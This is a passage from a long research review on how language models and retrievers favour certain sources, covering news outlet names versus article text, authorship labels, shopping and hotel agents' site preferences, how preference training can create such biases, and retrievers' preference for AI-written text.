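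Dai and colleagues conclude that swapping the names almost fully reverses the lean. That fits Llama 3.1 8B, where the name accounts for most of the effect, but not GPT-4o, which still cited the left-leaning text more often when it carried a right-leaning outlet's name. For GPT-4o, the text contributed nearly twice as much as the name. All five models are now old, but GPT-4o was the most capable of them, so it would be risky to assume that names matter more than text in current systems.

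In another test, the models classified articles as left-leaning or right-leaning. GPT-4o was right 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone, but only 64% of the time from the text alone, where guessing would give 50%. The other models scored 54 to 59% from the text. A model that can barely tell which way an article leans from its text is unlikely to be choosing that text for its politics. The part of the skew that comes from the text may depend more on how clearly or directly the articles answer the question.

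The part of the bias that comes from the name may not be political either. An outlet's name signals its reputation for accuracy as well as its politics, and swapping names swaps both. In Khan and colleagues' tests, centrist outlets also ranked highly, which fits a preference for reputation better than a preference for the left. A cleaner test would pair outlets that have equally good records for accuracy but different politics. If the political lean disappeared, the model would be favoring reliability, and the original lean would be a side effect of which outlets have good reputations.

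The distinction matters for predicting or correcting the skew. If the model favors the outlet, it will cite a conservative column in *The New York Times* but not a progressive one in an obscure right-leaning paper. Dai and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by publishing right-leaning articles under a left-leaning outlet's name.

### Telling the model to be unbiased

Khan and colleagues told the models to set aside preconceived notions about news sources and judge only the quality of the article. This did little, and sometimes made the models favor left-leaning and centrist outlets more. Dai and colleagues tried two instructions, one asking for an unbiased answer and unbiased citations, and another that also asked the model to analyze the political bias of each article first. The lean to the left grew in nearly all cases.

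Models can follow instructions about how to choose, so this result needs another explanation. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano choose between sellers on Amazon, telling it to focus on price raised how often it picked the cheapest offer from 48% to 70%. The model could see and compare prices. An instruction to be unbiased is vaguer, and a model could follow it by choosing an outlet known for being unbiased, which would make the name matter more. Neither team tested this explanation.

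Removing the names reduces the part of the skew that depends on them. But Dai and colleagues advise against it as a remedy, because names also help a model avoid unreliable sites. A deployer that hid every name might reduce the political lean but get more citations to low-quality sources.

### Invented sources with no track record

Real outlets have politics, histories and famous scandals, and swapping their names changes all of these at once. Schuster and colleagues avoided this by inventing names for local newspapers, government agencies, private individuals and social media users. They also used facts about fictional people, buildings and events. Each of the 7,440 test items consisted of two tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The tables had the same format, so style could not give one an advantage.

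The researchers first recorded the model's probability of choosing each answer with no sources shown. They then added the sources and measured the change:

$$SP = P(\text{A} \mid \text{with sources}) - P(\text{A} \mid \text{without sources})$$

If $SP$ is positive, A's source made the model more likely to choose A's version of the fact. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any tendency to favor one answer for other reasons.

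Overall, the 13 models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favored newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. To test whether any large number would have this effect, the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. None of these sources has a known political leaning, so models can favor a source based only on its apparent standing.

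The order of preference was easy to overturn. When two social media users backed one version of a fact in separate tables and a government agency backed the other, the models switched to the users' version, and $SP$ moved by 34 points on average. The models were mostly responding to repeated text rather than to the number of independent sources. When the researchers listed both users above a single table, $SP$ moved by only 6 points and the models stayed with the government. When they showed the same user's table twice, it moved by 30 points.

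This complicates the search for a cause in a deployed system. An assistant may keep repeating a claim from obscure blogs over one from a statistics office because its search tool returned five copies of the same blog post. A tester would have to remove the duplicates before concluding that the model prefers blogs.

Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Additional training worked better. Schuster and colleagues finetuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with and without repeated tables, and also used a prompt about credibility. When a government agency was compared with repeated information that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 46 points to 10, and the model kept about 73% of its original preference for the government. All 13 models are open models from 2024 and early 2025 that answered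 without reasoning first. A model that reasons step by step might notice that two tables are copies.

### Human and AI authors

A label can also name a type of author. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues tested whether models cite a document more when a label attributes it to a human (*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, 2024). They gave each model a question and ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. They also had Llama 3 rewrite the documents while keeping the same content. They then showed the models the documents with true labels, false labels or no labels.

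Authorship labels changed how often Llama 3 8B cited the right document, even though the text stayed the same. In one condition, a human had written the document with the answer and an AI had rewritten the other nine. With no labels, 53.5% of the model's citations went to the right document. True labels raised this to 59.9%, and false labels, which credited the right document to an AI and the others to humans, lowered it to 44.8%.

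The effect also appeared when all ten documents had the same kind of author. With only human-written documents, Llama 3 gave 57.4% of its citations to the correct document when only that document was labeled "Human" and 45.7% when only that document was labeled "LLM". For GPT-4, the figures were 69.1% and 65.8%. The labels had no consistent effect on whether the answers were correct, so, like document order, they affected the citations more than the answers.

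Mistral 7B showed the same preference, but all three models are very old. The GPT-4 version dates from March 2023. The labels are also artificial, since few web pages are labeled as AI-written. Still, the experiment shows that a model can prefer text labeled as human-written regardless of how it responds to AI-written text itself.

The preference doesn't depend on one particular wording of the labels. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested how AI models and people judged imitations of literary styles. When the labels were correct, AI models chose the AI-written passage only 29.8% of the time. The bias was about as large when the labels just read "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" as it was with the original labels, which could have been unfair because one mentioned GPT-4 and the other named a literary author.

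### When the name does not fit the text

A swap can create a combination that would never occur naturally, such as a socialist magazine praising tax cuts. The model may then respond to the mismatch instead of the name.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found an extreme case. Four models rated how much they agreed with 4,800 short statements under ten different attributions, for 192,000 ratings. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". The model's written reasoning referred to the expectation that a Chinese person would support the One-China principle, which the statement contradicted. This suggests that the score fell because of that mismatch rather than a general distrust of Chinese people. Compared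 with no label, the Chinese label lowered the model's agreement by an average of 24 points on statements about international politics, but raised it by about one point on statements about the war in Gaza. Testing only statements about Taiwan would have made the model look strongly biased against Chinese sources on every subject.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that the scores AI models gave a text also depended on the author named. Claude scored one text 0.77 points higher when the label credited a rival company's model, while Gemini scored a different text 0.28 points lower when the label credited a rival's model.

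Masking the names helps check whether mismatches between name and text distort the result. If the effects of name and text add together, the result with no names should fall halfway between the results with true and swapped names. It does so to within a point for all five models in Dai and colleagues' main experiment, which suggests that mismatches didn't distort it much. The check fails for some questions with a political slant. When GPT-4o wrote the questions from the right-leaning article alone, Qwen2.5 14B scored −14.6 with no names, −21.5 with true names and −26.0 with swapped names. Adding names moved its citations to the right whether the names were true or swapped, so no single name effect can describe the result. For GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, these questions reversed the effect, and the names of right-leaning outlets attracted more citations. These two models are exceptions to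 Dai and colleagues' report that their pattern held for slanted questions.

### Recognizing the source without its name

A swap also fails if the model can tell who really published the text. It may have read the article in training, or recognize the outlet's style. Part of its preference for the real source then remains after the label is changed, and the tester counts it as an effect of the text. This could explain some of the large text effect for GPT-4o, which was also the best at guessing an article's leaning from the text.

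Dai and colleagues used articles from 2024 because most developers reported that their models' training data ended earlier. Newer models' training data may well include these articles, so anyone repeating the experiment today needs new ones. Khan and colleagues released their collection software for this reason.

Rewriting the articles removes most of the outlet's style, but the rewriting model adds its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) raises this problem about experiments in which models grade AI-written texts under real models' names. In one such experiment, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, including when Claude and Gemini were the graders. Claude appeared to favor itself, but it may have been responding to Claude's good reputation or recognizing its own style. Invented names remove the reputation, and plain tables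 like those of Schuster and colleagues remove the style, but the test then no longer measures how a model treats any real outlet.

A test can also keep the name fixed and change the style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) uses a style swap to test whether style alone makes models doubt true entertainment stories. It also describes earlier work in which rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets lowered fake-news detectors' scores by up to 38%. Style can therefore signal a source even when the name is masked.

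Replacing a source's name with its web address or social media handle can also change a model's choices. Khan and colleagues repeated their tests with these substitutions. The rankings were mostly similar, but GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name, 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% under the address of its X account. The model apparently didn't connect the handle with the organization. The rate didn't drop like this under the organization's own web address.

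Search tools usually give the model both a title and a web address. Swapping only the names therefore gives the model two conflicting labels, and masking only the names leaves the source visible in the address. A swap that uses only names could also overstate the advantage an outlet gets on social media, where the model may see only a handle.

### Where the preferences come from

A model has to learn any preference for a real outlet's name, so Khan and colleagues looked for evidence of where that learning happened. They say they did not establish the cause.

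Meta and DeepSeek each trained a version of the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta trained its version to follow instructions, and DeepSeek trained its version on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. When the two versions chose between news articles, the standard deviation of the outlets' preference rates was 19.0 points for Meta's and 4.1 for DeepSeek's. Since pretraining was the same, the later training must have caused the difference. But the preference itself could still come from pretraining, if both versions learned the same reputations there and DeepSeek's training made the model less likely to act on them. Among scientific journals and conferences, DeepSeek's version had the stronger preferences, at 10.8 points against 6.9 for Meta's.

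Pretraining probably plays a part. When models from different companies had strong preferences, they tended to rank the outlets similarly, and the most obvious thing these companies share is text from the web. A role for pretraining is also consistent with Itzhak and colleagues' finding that models' cognitive biases depend more on pretraining than on finetuning.

Khan and colleagues tested one simple version of this idea, that a model favors an outlet because its name often appears near the phrase "journalistic standards". They counted the documents containing both the outlet's name and the phrase in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News often appeared with the phrase but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often but ranked high.

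This rules out very little. A count includes articles that accuse an outlet of violating journalistic standards along with those that praise it, so an outlet that attracts a lot of criticism would have a high count and a bad reputation. The developers also haven't published their training data, so the researchers had to assume that these collections resemble it. A better test would run the same label swap on a set of cross-tuned models like Itzhak and colleagues', to see whether pretraining or finetuning determines which outlets the models favor.

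## Source preference in agents that run their own searches

Label swaps such as those of Khan and colleagues compare two texts that the tester made equal. An agent that runs its own searches rarely gets such a pair. For example, Amazon and eBay return different shirts with different descriptions, and the search engine sets their order. Song and colleagues tested whether agents still favor some sites under these conditions, whether the sites' names cause this preference, and how a model could acquire it.

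Twelve models received 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for scientific papers. For each request, the agent wrote a query for a commercial search service and received up to ten live results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. It could select any number of results, or search again first. It couldn't open any pages, so it saw only these details about each item. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, to GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in 2026. Many were small or built for speed, and larger agents that read whole pages might behave differently.

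### Why raw selection rates mislead

Suppose an agent selects 40% of the Walmart results it sees and 25% of the eBay results. Walmart's products may fit the requests better, the search engine may list them higher, or they may tend to appear next to weaker competitors. Song and colleagues had to rule out all three explanations before they could say that an agent favors Walmart.

To compare items that fit equally well, the researchers used a list of requirements for each request. For example, a request for a machine-washable blue shirt under $50 has three requirements. The product requests came with these lists, and a language model wrote the lists for hotels and papers. Another model, Qwen3.8 27B, then judged which requirements each result met. It saw only the title and extract, with site names and addresses removed. A judge that could see the names might share the agents' preferences and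 mark requirements as met when Walmart's products don't meet them. The researchers would then have compared Walmart's products with better ones from other sites, which would hide part of the agents' preference for Walmart. On a sample of 850 results, the judge agreed with human annotators on 85 to 89% of requirements, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

A matched pair is two results from different sites, in the same list, that meet exactly the same requirements. Meeting the same number of requirements isn't enough. For example, a washable blue shirt for $60 doesn't match a blue shirt for $40 that needs dry cleaning.

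To remove the effect of position, the researchers rotated each list, as Blankenstein and colleagues did with software tools. They then compared the two items when each was in first place, when each was in second place, and so on. If $Y_i$ is 1 when the agent selects item $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the result of one comparison is

$$D = Y_i - Y_j$$

This is 1 if the agent selected only item $i$, −1 if it selected only item $j$, and 0 if it selected both or neither.

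Averaging $D$ for each site would still be unfair to sites with strong competitors. Khan and colleagues' preference rates have the same problem. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source a rating $\beta$ based on whom it beat as well as how often. Winning against a highly rated source raises the rating more than winning against a weak one. For a source $s$ and a rival $r$, the chances of the three results are in the ratio

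$$P(\text{only } s) : P(\text{only } r) : P(\text{tie}) = e^{\beta_s} : e^{\beta_r} : \nu\, e^{(\beta_s+\beta_r)/2}$$

where a larger $\nu$ means more ties. The researchers set the average rating to zero and defined a source's preference score as its expected $D$ against an average source:

$$\tau_s = \frac{e^{\beta_s} - 1}{e^{\beta_s} + 1 + \nu\, e^{\beta_s/2}}$$

For a rating of 0.5 and a tie parameter of 1, this gives

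$$\tau_s = \frac{1.649 - 1}{1.649 + 1 + 1.284} = \frac{0.649}{3.933} \approx 0.165$$

The agent would select an item from this source 16.5 percentage points more often than a matched item from an average source. If $\nu$ were 4, the agent would select both items or neither much more often, and the same rating would give a difference of only 8.3 points.

The researchers called a source preferred if its rating was significantly above zero, dispreferred if it was significantly below, and neutral otherwise. A source may be classed as neutral just because there is too little data on it. Giving each source a single rating is also a simplification. The model's predictions for particular pairs of sites correlated with the actual results at 0.54 to 0.76, so some sites do better against certain other sites than their ratings imply.

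Matching only removes differences that the tester measured. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels and estimated how much each model favored five big chains after accounting for price and quality. Of the 23 models that didn't just pick by position, 11 favored all five chains over independent hotels. When Kireyev also accounted for neighborhood, only seven did. For GPT-5.4, belonging to Wyndham had seemed to multiply a hotel's odds of being chosen by about 9, but that estimate fell to 3.4 after the neighborhood adjustment.

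Song and colleagues' pairs can also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how detailed the description is or what kind of page it comes from. The preference score therefore measures source skew after removing two of its possible causes. The researchers had to change the source's identity to find out whether it is a cause.

### Which sites the agents favored

The table shows the preference scores, in percentage points, of eight common sites with five of the 12 models.

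| Site | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (products) | −6 | +16 | +6 | +27 | +26 |
| Walmart (products) | +11 | +24 | +11 | +25 | +20 |
| eBay (products) | −18 | +23 | +12 | −1 | +1 |
| Booking.com (hotels) | +11 | +15 | +6 | +10 | +21 |
| Expedia (hotels) | −5 | −9 | −6 | −21 | −18 |
| Facebook (hotels) | −52 | −42 | −43 | −43 | −46 |
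| arXiv (papers) | +34 | +28 | +29 | +25 | +32 |
| Medium (papers) | −24 | −23 | −26 | −11 | −24 |

All 12 models favored some sites and avoided others in every domain. For the four most common sites in each domain, 110 of the 144 scores differed significantly from zero, with a median of +15 for favored sites and −18 for avoided ones. Most of the rarer sites were neutral.

The models mostly agreed on which of these 12 common sites to favor. No model preferred a site that another avoided, except for Amazon and eBay, which only GPT-5.4 nano avoided. On eBay, it differed by 41 points from GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same developer. Kireyev likewise found that two models from the same provider were no more alike in their hotel-brand preferences than two from different providers. If this also holds for news outlets, the similarity Yang found in the outlets cited by each provider's models more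 likely comes from a shared search index or publisher deals than from the models' own preferences.

Some of the largest scores may reflect the type of page more than the site. A hotel's Facebook page can mention the pool and free breakfast that the user asked for, but comparing rooms and prices there is awkward. No requirement covers that awkwardness, so the judge would treat the page as equal to a Booking.com listing. Comparisons between similar sites are better evidence of a preference. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

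### When the worse item wins

Song and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one item met every requirement the other did, plus one more. They called it an inversion when the agent selected only the worse item. The table shows the median inversion rate across models and domains, counting only cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two.

| Worse item's source | Better item's source | Inversions |
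|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

If the source made no difference, the three rates would be about the same. Random mistakes by the judge can't explain the gap, because they would mislabel some equal or better items as "worse" in every row. But the type of page could explain part of it. An agent that passes over a Facebook post for a Walmart listing with one detail missing may be serving its user well. Inversions therefore measure how strongly a source's name, together with everything else that comes with the source, can outweigh a requirement.

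Being dispreferred usually hurt a site more than being preferred helped it. GPT-5.6 Luna chose a worse product from a preferred shop over a better one from a neutral shop 30% of the time, but it chose a worse product from a neutral shop over a better one from a dispreferred shop 78% of the time. A shop that agents avoid may therefore gain little by improving its products.

### Hiding the source and swapping it

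To see how much of this depends on the visible source, Song and colleagues replayed the saved searches of 11 models, leaving out Gemini because of its cost. They first removed the web addresses and replaced site names in the text with "the website". They then restored the addresses, and finally the site names.

Revealing the source raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of disfavored sites by 5.9, so the gap grew by almost 12 points. For nine of the 11 models, the address alone accounted for more than 80% of this change. A tester who masked the names but left the addresses visible would have missed most of the effect.

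The small difference between the last two conditions also helps rule out a statistical explanation. The researchers classified sites as preferred because they scored high in the original runs. Some of those scores were probably high by luck and would tend to fall in any rerun. But the runs that showed only the address were also reruns, and for most models their scores were almost as extreme as the original ones. Luck in the original runs therefore can't account for much of the drop when the address was also missing.

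Hiding the source probably leaves most of the gap in place. The common sites had median scores of +15 and −18, so if they are typical, a change of about 6 points removes less than half of the advantage or disadvantage. The rest could come from better descriptions, more suitable pages, or recognizing the site without its name. One eBay result in the study reads "New with tags; Quantity. 1 available; Item number", which looks like an eBay listing. The 6 points may therefore understate the source's influence. But a full web address often shows whether a link leads to a product or a list of search results, so part of the 6 points may have nothing to do with the source's identity.

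For the swap, the researchers used matched pairs with one item from a preferred site and one from a dispreferred site. They masked the site names in the text, showed each item with only a site's main address, and then exchanged the addresses. They showed both versions in both orders, and the agent had to choose exactly one item each time. The measure was

$$T_+ - T_-$$

where $T_+$ is the share of choices that went to the item with the preferred address and $T_-$ is the share that went to the other.

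Across the 12 models, the effect was 19 to 65 points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 2.5 to 24 for hotels. The smallest effect was for Llama 4 Scout choosing hotels, and the largest, 64.7 points, was for Llama 4 Maverick choosing products. In Maverick's product choices, an item won about 82% of the time with the preferred shop's address and 18% with the other shop's. The effect was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The three exceptions were all for hotels, and one of them, Gemini, had only 15 pairs.

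These effects are not directly comparable to the much smaller 6-point effect of masking, because masking compares a known source with an unknown one, while a swap compares a preferred source with a dispreferred one. The closer equivalent in the masking experiment is the 12-point change in the gap.

The choice also differs because an agent working from a real list can select both items or neither, and in those cases the source often has no effect on the outcome. For two sources with ratings of +0.5 and −0.5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first a lead of 46 percentage points if the agent has to choose one, 32 if the tie parameter $\nu$ is 1, and 17 if $\nu$ is 4. The lead shrinks because ties become more common, although the preference is the same in all three cases.

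A name has the most influence when a model must choose between well-matched items. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which AI models recommended skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. The models always chose the well-known brand over invented ones.

Masking is therefore the better guide to how much of an existing skew depends on the model seeing the source. A swap shows how much an item could gain by appearing on a different site when the choice is otherwise close. The 64.7 points are not the share of sales a shop loses because of its name.

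### Guessing a missing price from the source

An agent can use a result's source to fill in missing information. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a user wanted Star Wars clothing for under $50, and neither result included a price. The agent chose Walmart over eBay because of "typical Walmart pricing". This may be a sensible guess, but it gives Walmart an advantage unrelated to the particular product.

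To test how much such guesses matter, the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products. Five models then chose the preferred shop less often, by widely varying amounts. For Tulu 3 8B, the rate fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, which removed three-quarters of its excess over 50%. For Qwen3.5 27B, it fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%, so the missing price explains almost none of that model's choices. The added price is also an extra line of text that draws attention away from the address. Adding an irrelevant line of the same length instead would show whether the price itself made the difference.

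The researchers also tried two system prompts. Telling the model that the source had no relation to the price changed the selection rate by at most 1.3 points. Khan's and Dai's teams saw a similar result when they asked models to be unbiased about news outlets. Telling the model that the dispreferred shop was usually cheap lowered the rate by 7.4 to 22.5 points.

Song and colleagues interpret this as replacing the model's preconception about prices. But for Qwen3.5 27B, claiming that the other shop was cheap had an effect of 22.5 points, while showing equal prices for both products had an effect of only 2.8 points. The claim must therefore have given the model a new reason to choose the other shop, as well as cancelling a belief that it was expensive, so the size of the effect doesn't show how much the original belief contributed.

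### Training that creates a preference

Agents tended to favor sites whose items met more requirements on average. Across the 20 most common sites for each model, the correlation between preference for a site and the average number of requirements its items met was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. A model might have learned this pattern in training and then favored those sites even when two items were equally good. Song and colleagues tested whether training can have this effect.

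They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of training a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. If $y_+$ is the better answer and $y_-$ the worse one, training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The model improves by making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Nothing in the formula indicates why an answer is better, so the model can learn to use any feature that tends to accompany the better answers.

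The researchers trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products under invented shop names, such as Kelto and Varnis. The better product in each pair met exactly one more requirement than the other. One shop, the target, sold the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs, depending on the condition. Each pair appeared in both orders. They then tested the models on new pairs of equally good products, showing every product under both names and in both positions.

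A second experiment used the same method with real shops, comparing Amazon with eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The table shows how often the models chose the target shop, or Amazon, when the products were equally good.

| Training condition | Chose the invented target shop | Chose Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| Target has the better product in 50% of pairs | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
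| Target has the better product in 80% of pairs | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Target has the better product in 20% of pairs | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

All three models learned to use the shop's name, even though the product descriptions alone were enough to make the right choice in every training pair. The labels depended only on which product met more requirements, so no one had to favor the shop on purpose for the models to learn this. Balanced training might remedy such a bias, since it brought the models' existing preference for Amazon close to zero, but the researchers tested this only on the kind of two-product choice used in training.

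These experiments show that preference training can create a source preference when a source often accompanies the better answer, but not that it created the preferences found in the 12 models. The success of balanced training doesn't show where the preference for Amazon came from either, since training can remove a preference however the model acquired it. To trace a preference to this kind of training, a researcher would need to find the pattern in the model's actual training data and show that the preference appeared, or grew, when the model trained on it.

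One of the models provides some evidence against such an origin. The Amazon experiment used a Tulu 3 8B checkpoint from before its developers' own preference training, and it already chose Amazon 58 to 63% of the time. At least part of this preference must therefore come from pretraining or from the first stage of finetuning, in which the model learned to imitate example answers.

Exposure alone can also create a preference. Blankenstein and colleagues continued the pretraining of Qwen3 8B on about 3.5 million tokens (roughly, word pieces) filled with descriptions of one language-identification tool. The tool's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, but only to 12.8% by the end. That is still below the 20% expected from random choice among the five equivalent tools, so how often a name appears in training is only part of the explanation.

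### Preferences that appear without examples

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, tested models at each stage of training to find the origin of their brand preferences. Language models typically name Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but recommend Brooks when asked for a recommendation. Across 102 models, the most common final recommendation differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of 42 product categories.

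Three open models have public checkpoints from after each stage of training: pretraining, imitating example answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Pretraining already linked the recommended brands with advice. After pretraining alone, the Tulu model completed a sentence recommending a good browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10 of 20. Learning from example answers mostly left the choice between the recommended brand and the well-known one unchanged. DPO then moved it toward the recommended brand by 11 to 24 points, depending on the model.

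This seems to fit Song and colleagues' explanation, but the training data doesn't. Parikh looked for recommendation requests in these 26 categories among 260,000 of the preference pairs used to train the OLMo 3 models. The better answer named the recommended brand first in three pairs, and the worse answer did so in one. The models can't have learned to favor Brooks or Firefox from so few direct examples. DPO also shifted preferences unrelated to brands, such as from ketchup to pesto when a model had to choose a sauce.

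Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the AI models that judged which answers were better. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu, and DPO moved Tulu's choices toward GPT-4o's favorite brands by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. This is suggestive, but Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. The timing is also uncertain for OLMo 3 7B, one of the three models. Its probabilities changed after DPO, but the brands it picked didn't change until reinforcement learning.

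Recommending a brand from memory differs from selecting a source from search results. Models in Parikh's study named Walmart as a supermarket but picked Aldi when asked for a recommendation, while all of Song and colleagues' agents favored Walmart's product pages. Still, Parikh's results show that searching the training data for a source's name isn't enough to rule out preference training as a cause.

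### Separating pretraining, finetuning and chance

Comparing checkpoints shows when a preference changes, but because each model is trained only once, some of the change could be due to the random order of the training data. Cross-tuning, which Itzhak and colleagues used to study cognitive biases, can separate this kind of chance from the effects of pretraining and finetuning because it repeats every combination of pretrained model and finetuning dataset with several random seeds. To apply it to source preferences, a researcher would give every resulting model the same source test and check whether preference scores are more alike among models with the same pretraining or among models with the same finetuning data.

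Several seeds are necessary because a single bias can vary widely by chance. Itzhak and colleagues found some biases that were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averaging three seeds gave a more stable pattern, which correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with the biases of the two original finetuned models.

They then measured how clearly the models formed groups, on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are perfectly separate. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for finetuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. Pretraining clearly mattered more than the finetuning data, but 0.104 is a low score, so models with the same pretraining still differed a lot. The experiment swapped only the example answers used in finetuning, so testing Song and colleagues' explanation would require swapping preference data too.

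Song and colleagues' results include one such comparison. Different developers finetuned Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from the same pretrained model. Across the 12 most common sites, their preference scores differ by an average of about 3 points, while Llama's scores differ from those of the other ten models by 5 to 13 points. This points to pretraining as the cause, but both are small models with fairly weak preferences, which also makes their scores similar. Khan and colleagues' comparison of Meta's and DeepSeek's versions of this same pretrained model shows that later training can change how strongly a model favors some sources.

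Research on another kind of bias shows how two stages of training can produce a bias together. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. This behavior depended largely on a few attention heads, components that pass information between words, which had already formed by the end of pretraining. Finetuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, was enough to activate them in chat. A tester who compared the model before and after finetuning would see the bias appear, even though the finetuning data contained no examples of it. If source preferences work the same way, they may not come from a single stage of training.

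## Whether retrievers favor text written by AI

The agents that Song and colleagues tested could see which site each result came from, but a retriever can favor some pages because of how they are written, without seeing a name or address. AI-text preference is a retriever's tendency to rank AI-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. Retrieval researchers call this "source bias", but it differs from a source preference, which depends on who published or sells an item. If search tools have an AI-text preference, AI-written pages could displace human-written ones from the results before the answering model reads anything.

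### Scoring a page against its AI rewrite

In a dense retriever, the usual kind of neural retriever, the list of numbers that represents a text is called an embedding, and the part of the model that produces it is the encoder. The retriever scores a document $d$ for a question $q$ by multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the results:

$$s(q,d) = \sum_{i} h_i(q)\, h_i(d)$$

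The encoder learns to give a question and its answer similar embeddings, but the embedding can also reflect style, so two documents with the same information can get different scores. Keyword search instead counts how often the question's words appear in the document and gives rarer words more weight.

The paired-rewrite test measures the effect of style:

1. Start with human-written passages and questions whose relevant passages are known.
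2. Have a language model rewrite every passage without changing its meaning.
3. Put both versions in one pool and let the retriever rank them for each question.
4. Compare how high the two versions of the relevant passage rank.

The usual measure is

$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{N_{\text{human}} - N_{\text{AI}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(N_{\text{human}} + N_{\text{AI}})} \times 100\%$$

where $N_{\text{human}}$ is the retriever's ranking quality when only the human versions count as correct, and $N_{\text{AI}}$ is the same for the AI versions. For the top result alone, $N$ is roughly the percentage of questions for which that version came first. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check, the retriever ANCE put the human version first for 15.3% of claims and the AI version first for 24.7%. The difference of −9.4 divided by the average of 20 gives −47%, and the minus sign means that ANCE favored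 AI text.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced this test in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* and found that neural retrievers generally ranked the AI versions higher. They suggested that AI rewrites have a more focused meaning and less noise, which makes them easier to match with a question. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2024) then built *Cocktail*, a larger benchmark of human passages and AI rewrites. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that keyword search had no consistent preference. This contrast made the bias look like a general property of neural retrievers.

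### The perplexity explanation

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, proposed that retrievers reward predictable text. Perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model to predict the words of a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid \text{context})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because language models write by picking likely words. In one set of passages about finance, the human originals had an average perplexity of 31, and their AI rewrites averaged 18.

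Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable (lower-perplexity) rewrites, and the retriever ANCE gave these higher scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in all three datasets.

The relationship between perplexity and retriever score is much weaker across individual documents than in averages, which hide the differences between documents. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared perplexity with score for about 57.6 million question–document pairs. The correlations for five retrievers were between −0.02 and −0.03, so perplexity accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in scores at most. Still, a small advantage can decide which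 of two nearly identical passages ranks first.

The temperature experiment could also be misleading if the rewrites differed slightly in meaning. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues drew a causal graph, in which each arrow is an assumed effect:

$$S \to P \to \hat{R}, \qquad M \to P, \qquad M \to R \to \hat{R}$$

$S$ is whether a human or an AI wrote the document, $P$ is its perplexity, $M$ is its meaning, $R$ is its true relevance to the question and $\hat{R}$ is the retriever's score. Meaning affects both perplexity and score. For example, a casual conversation is more predictable than a research paper and answers different questions. Comparing perplexity with score directly would therefore mix the effect of perplexity on the score with the effect of meaning.

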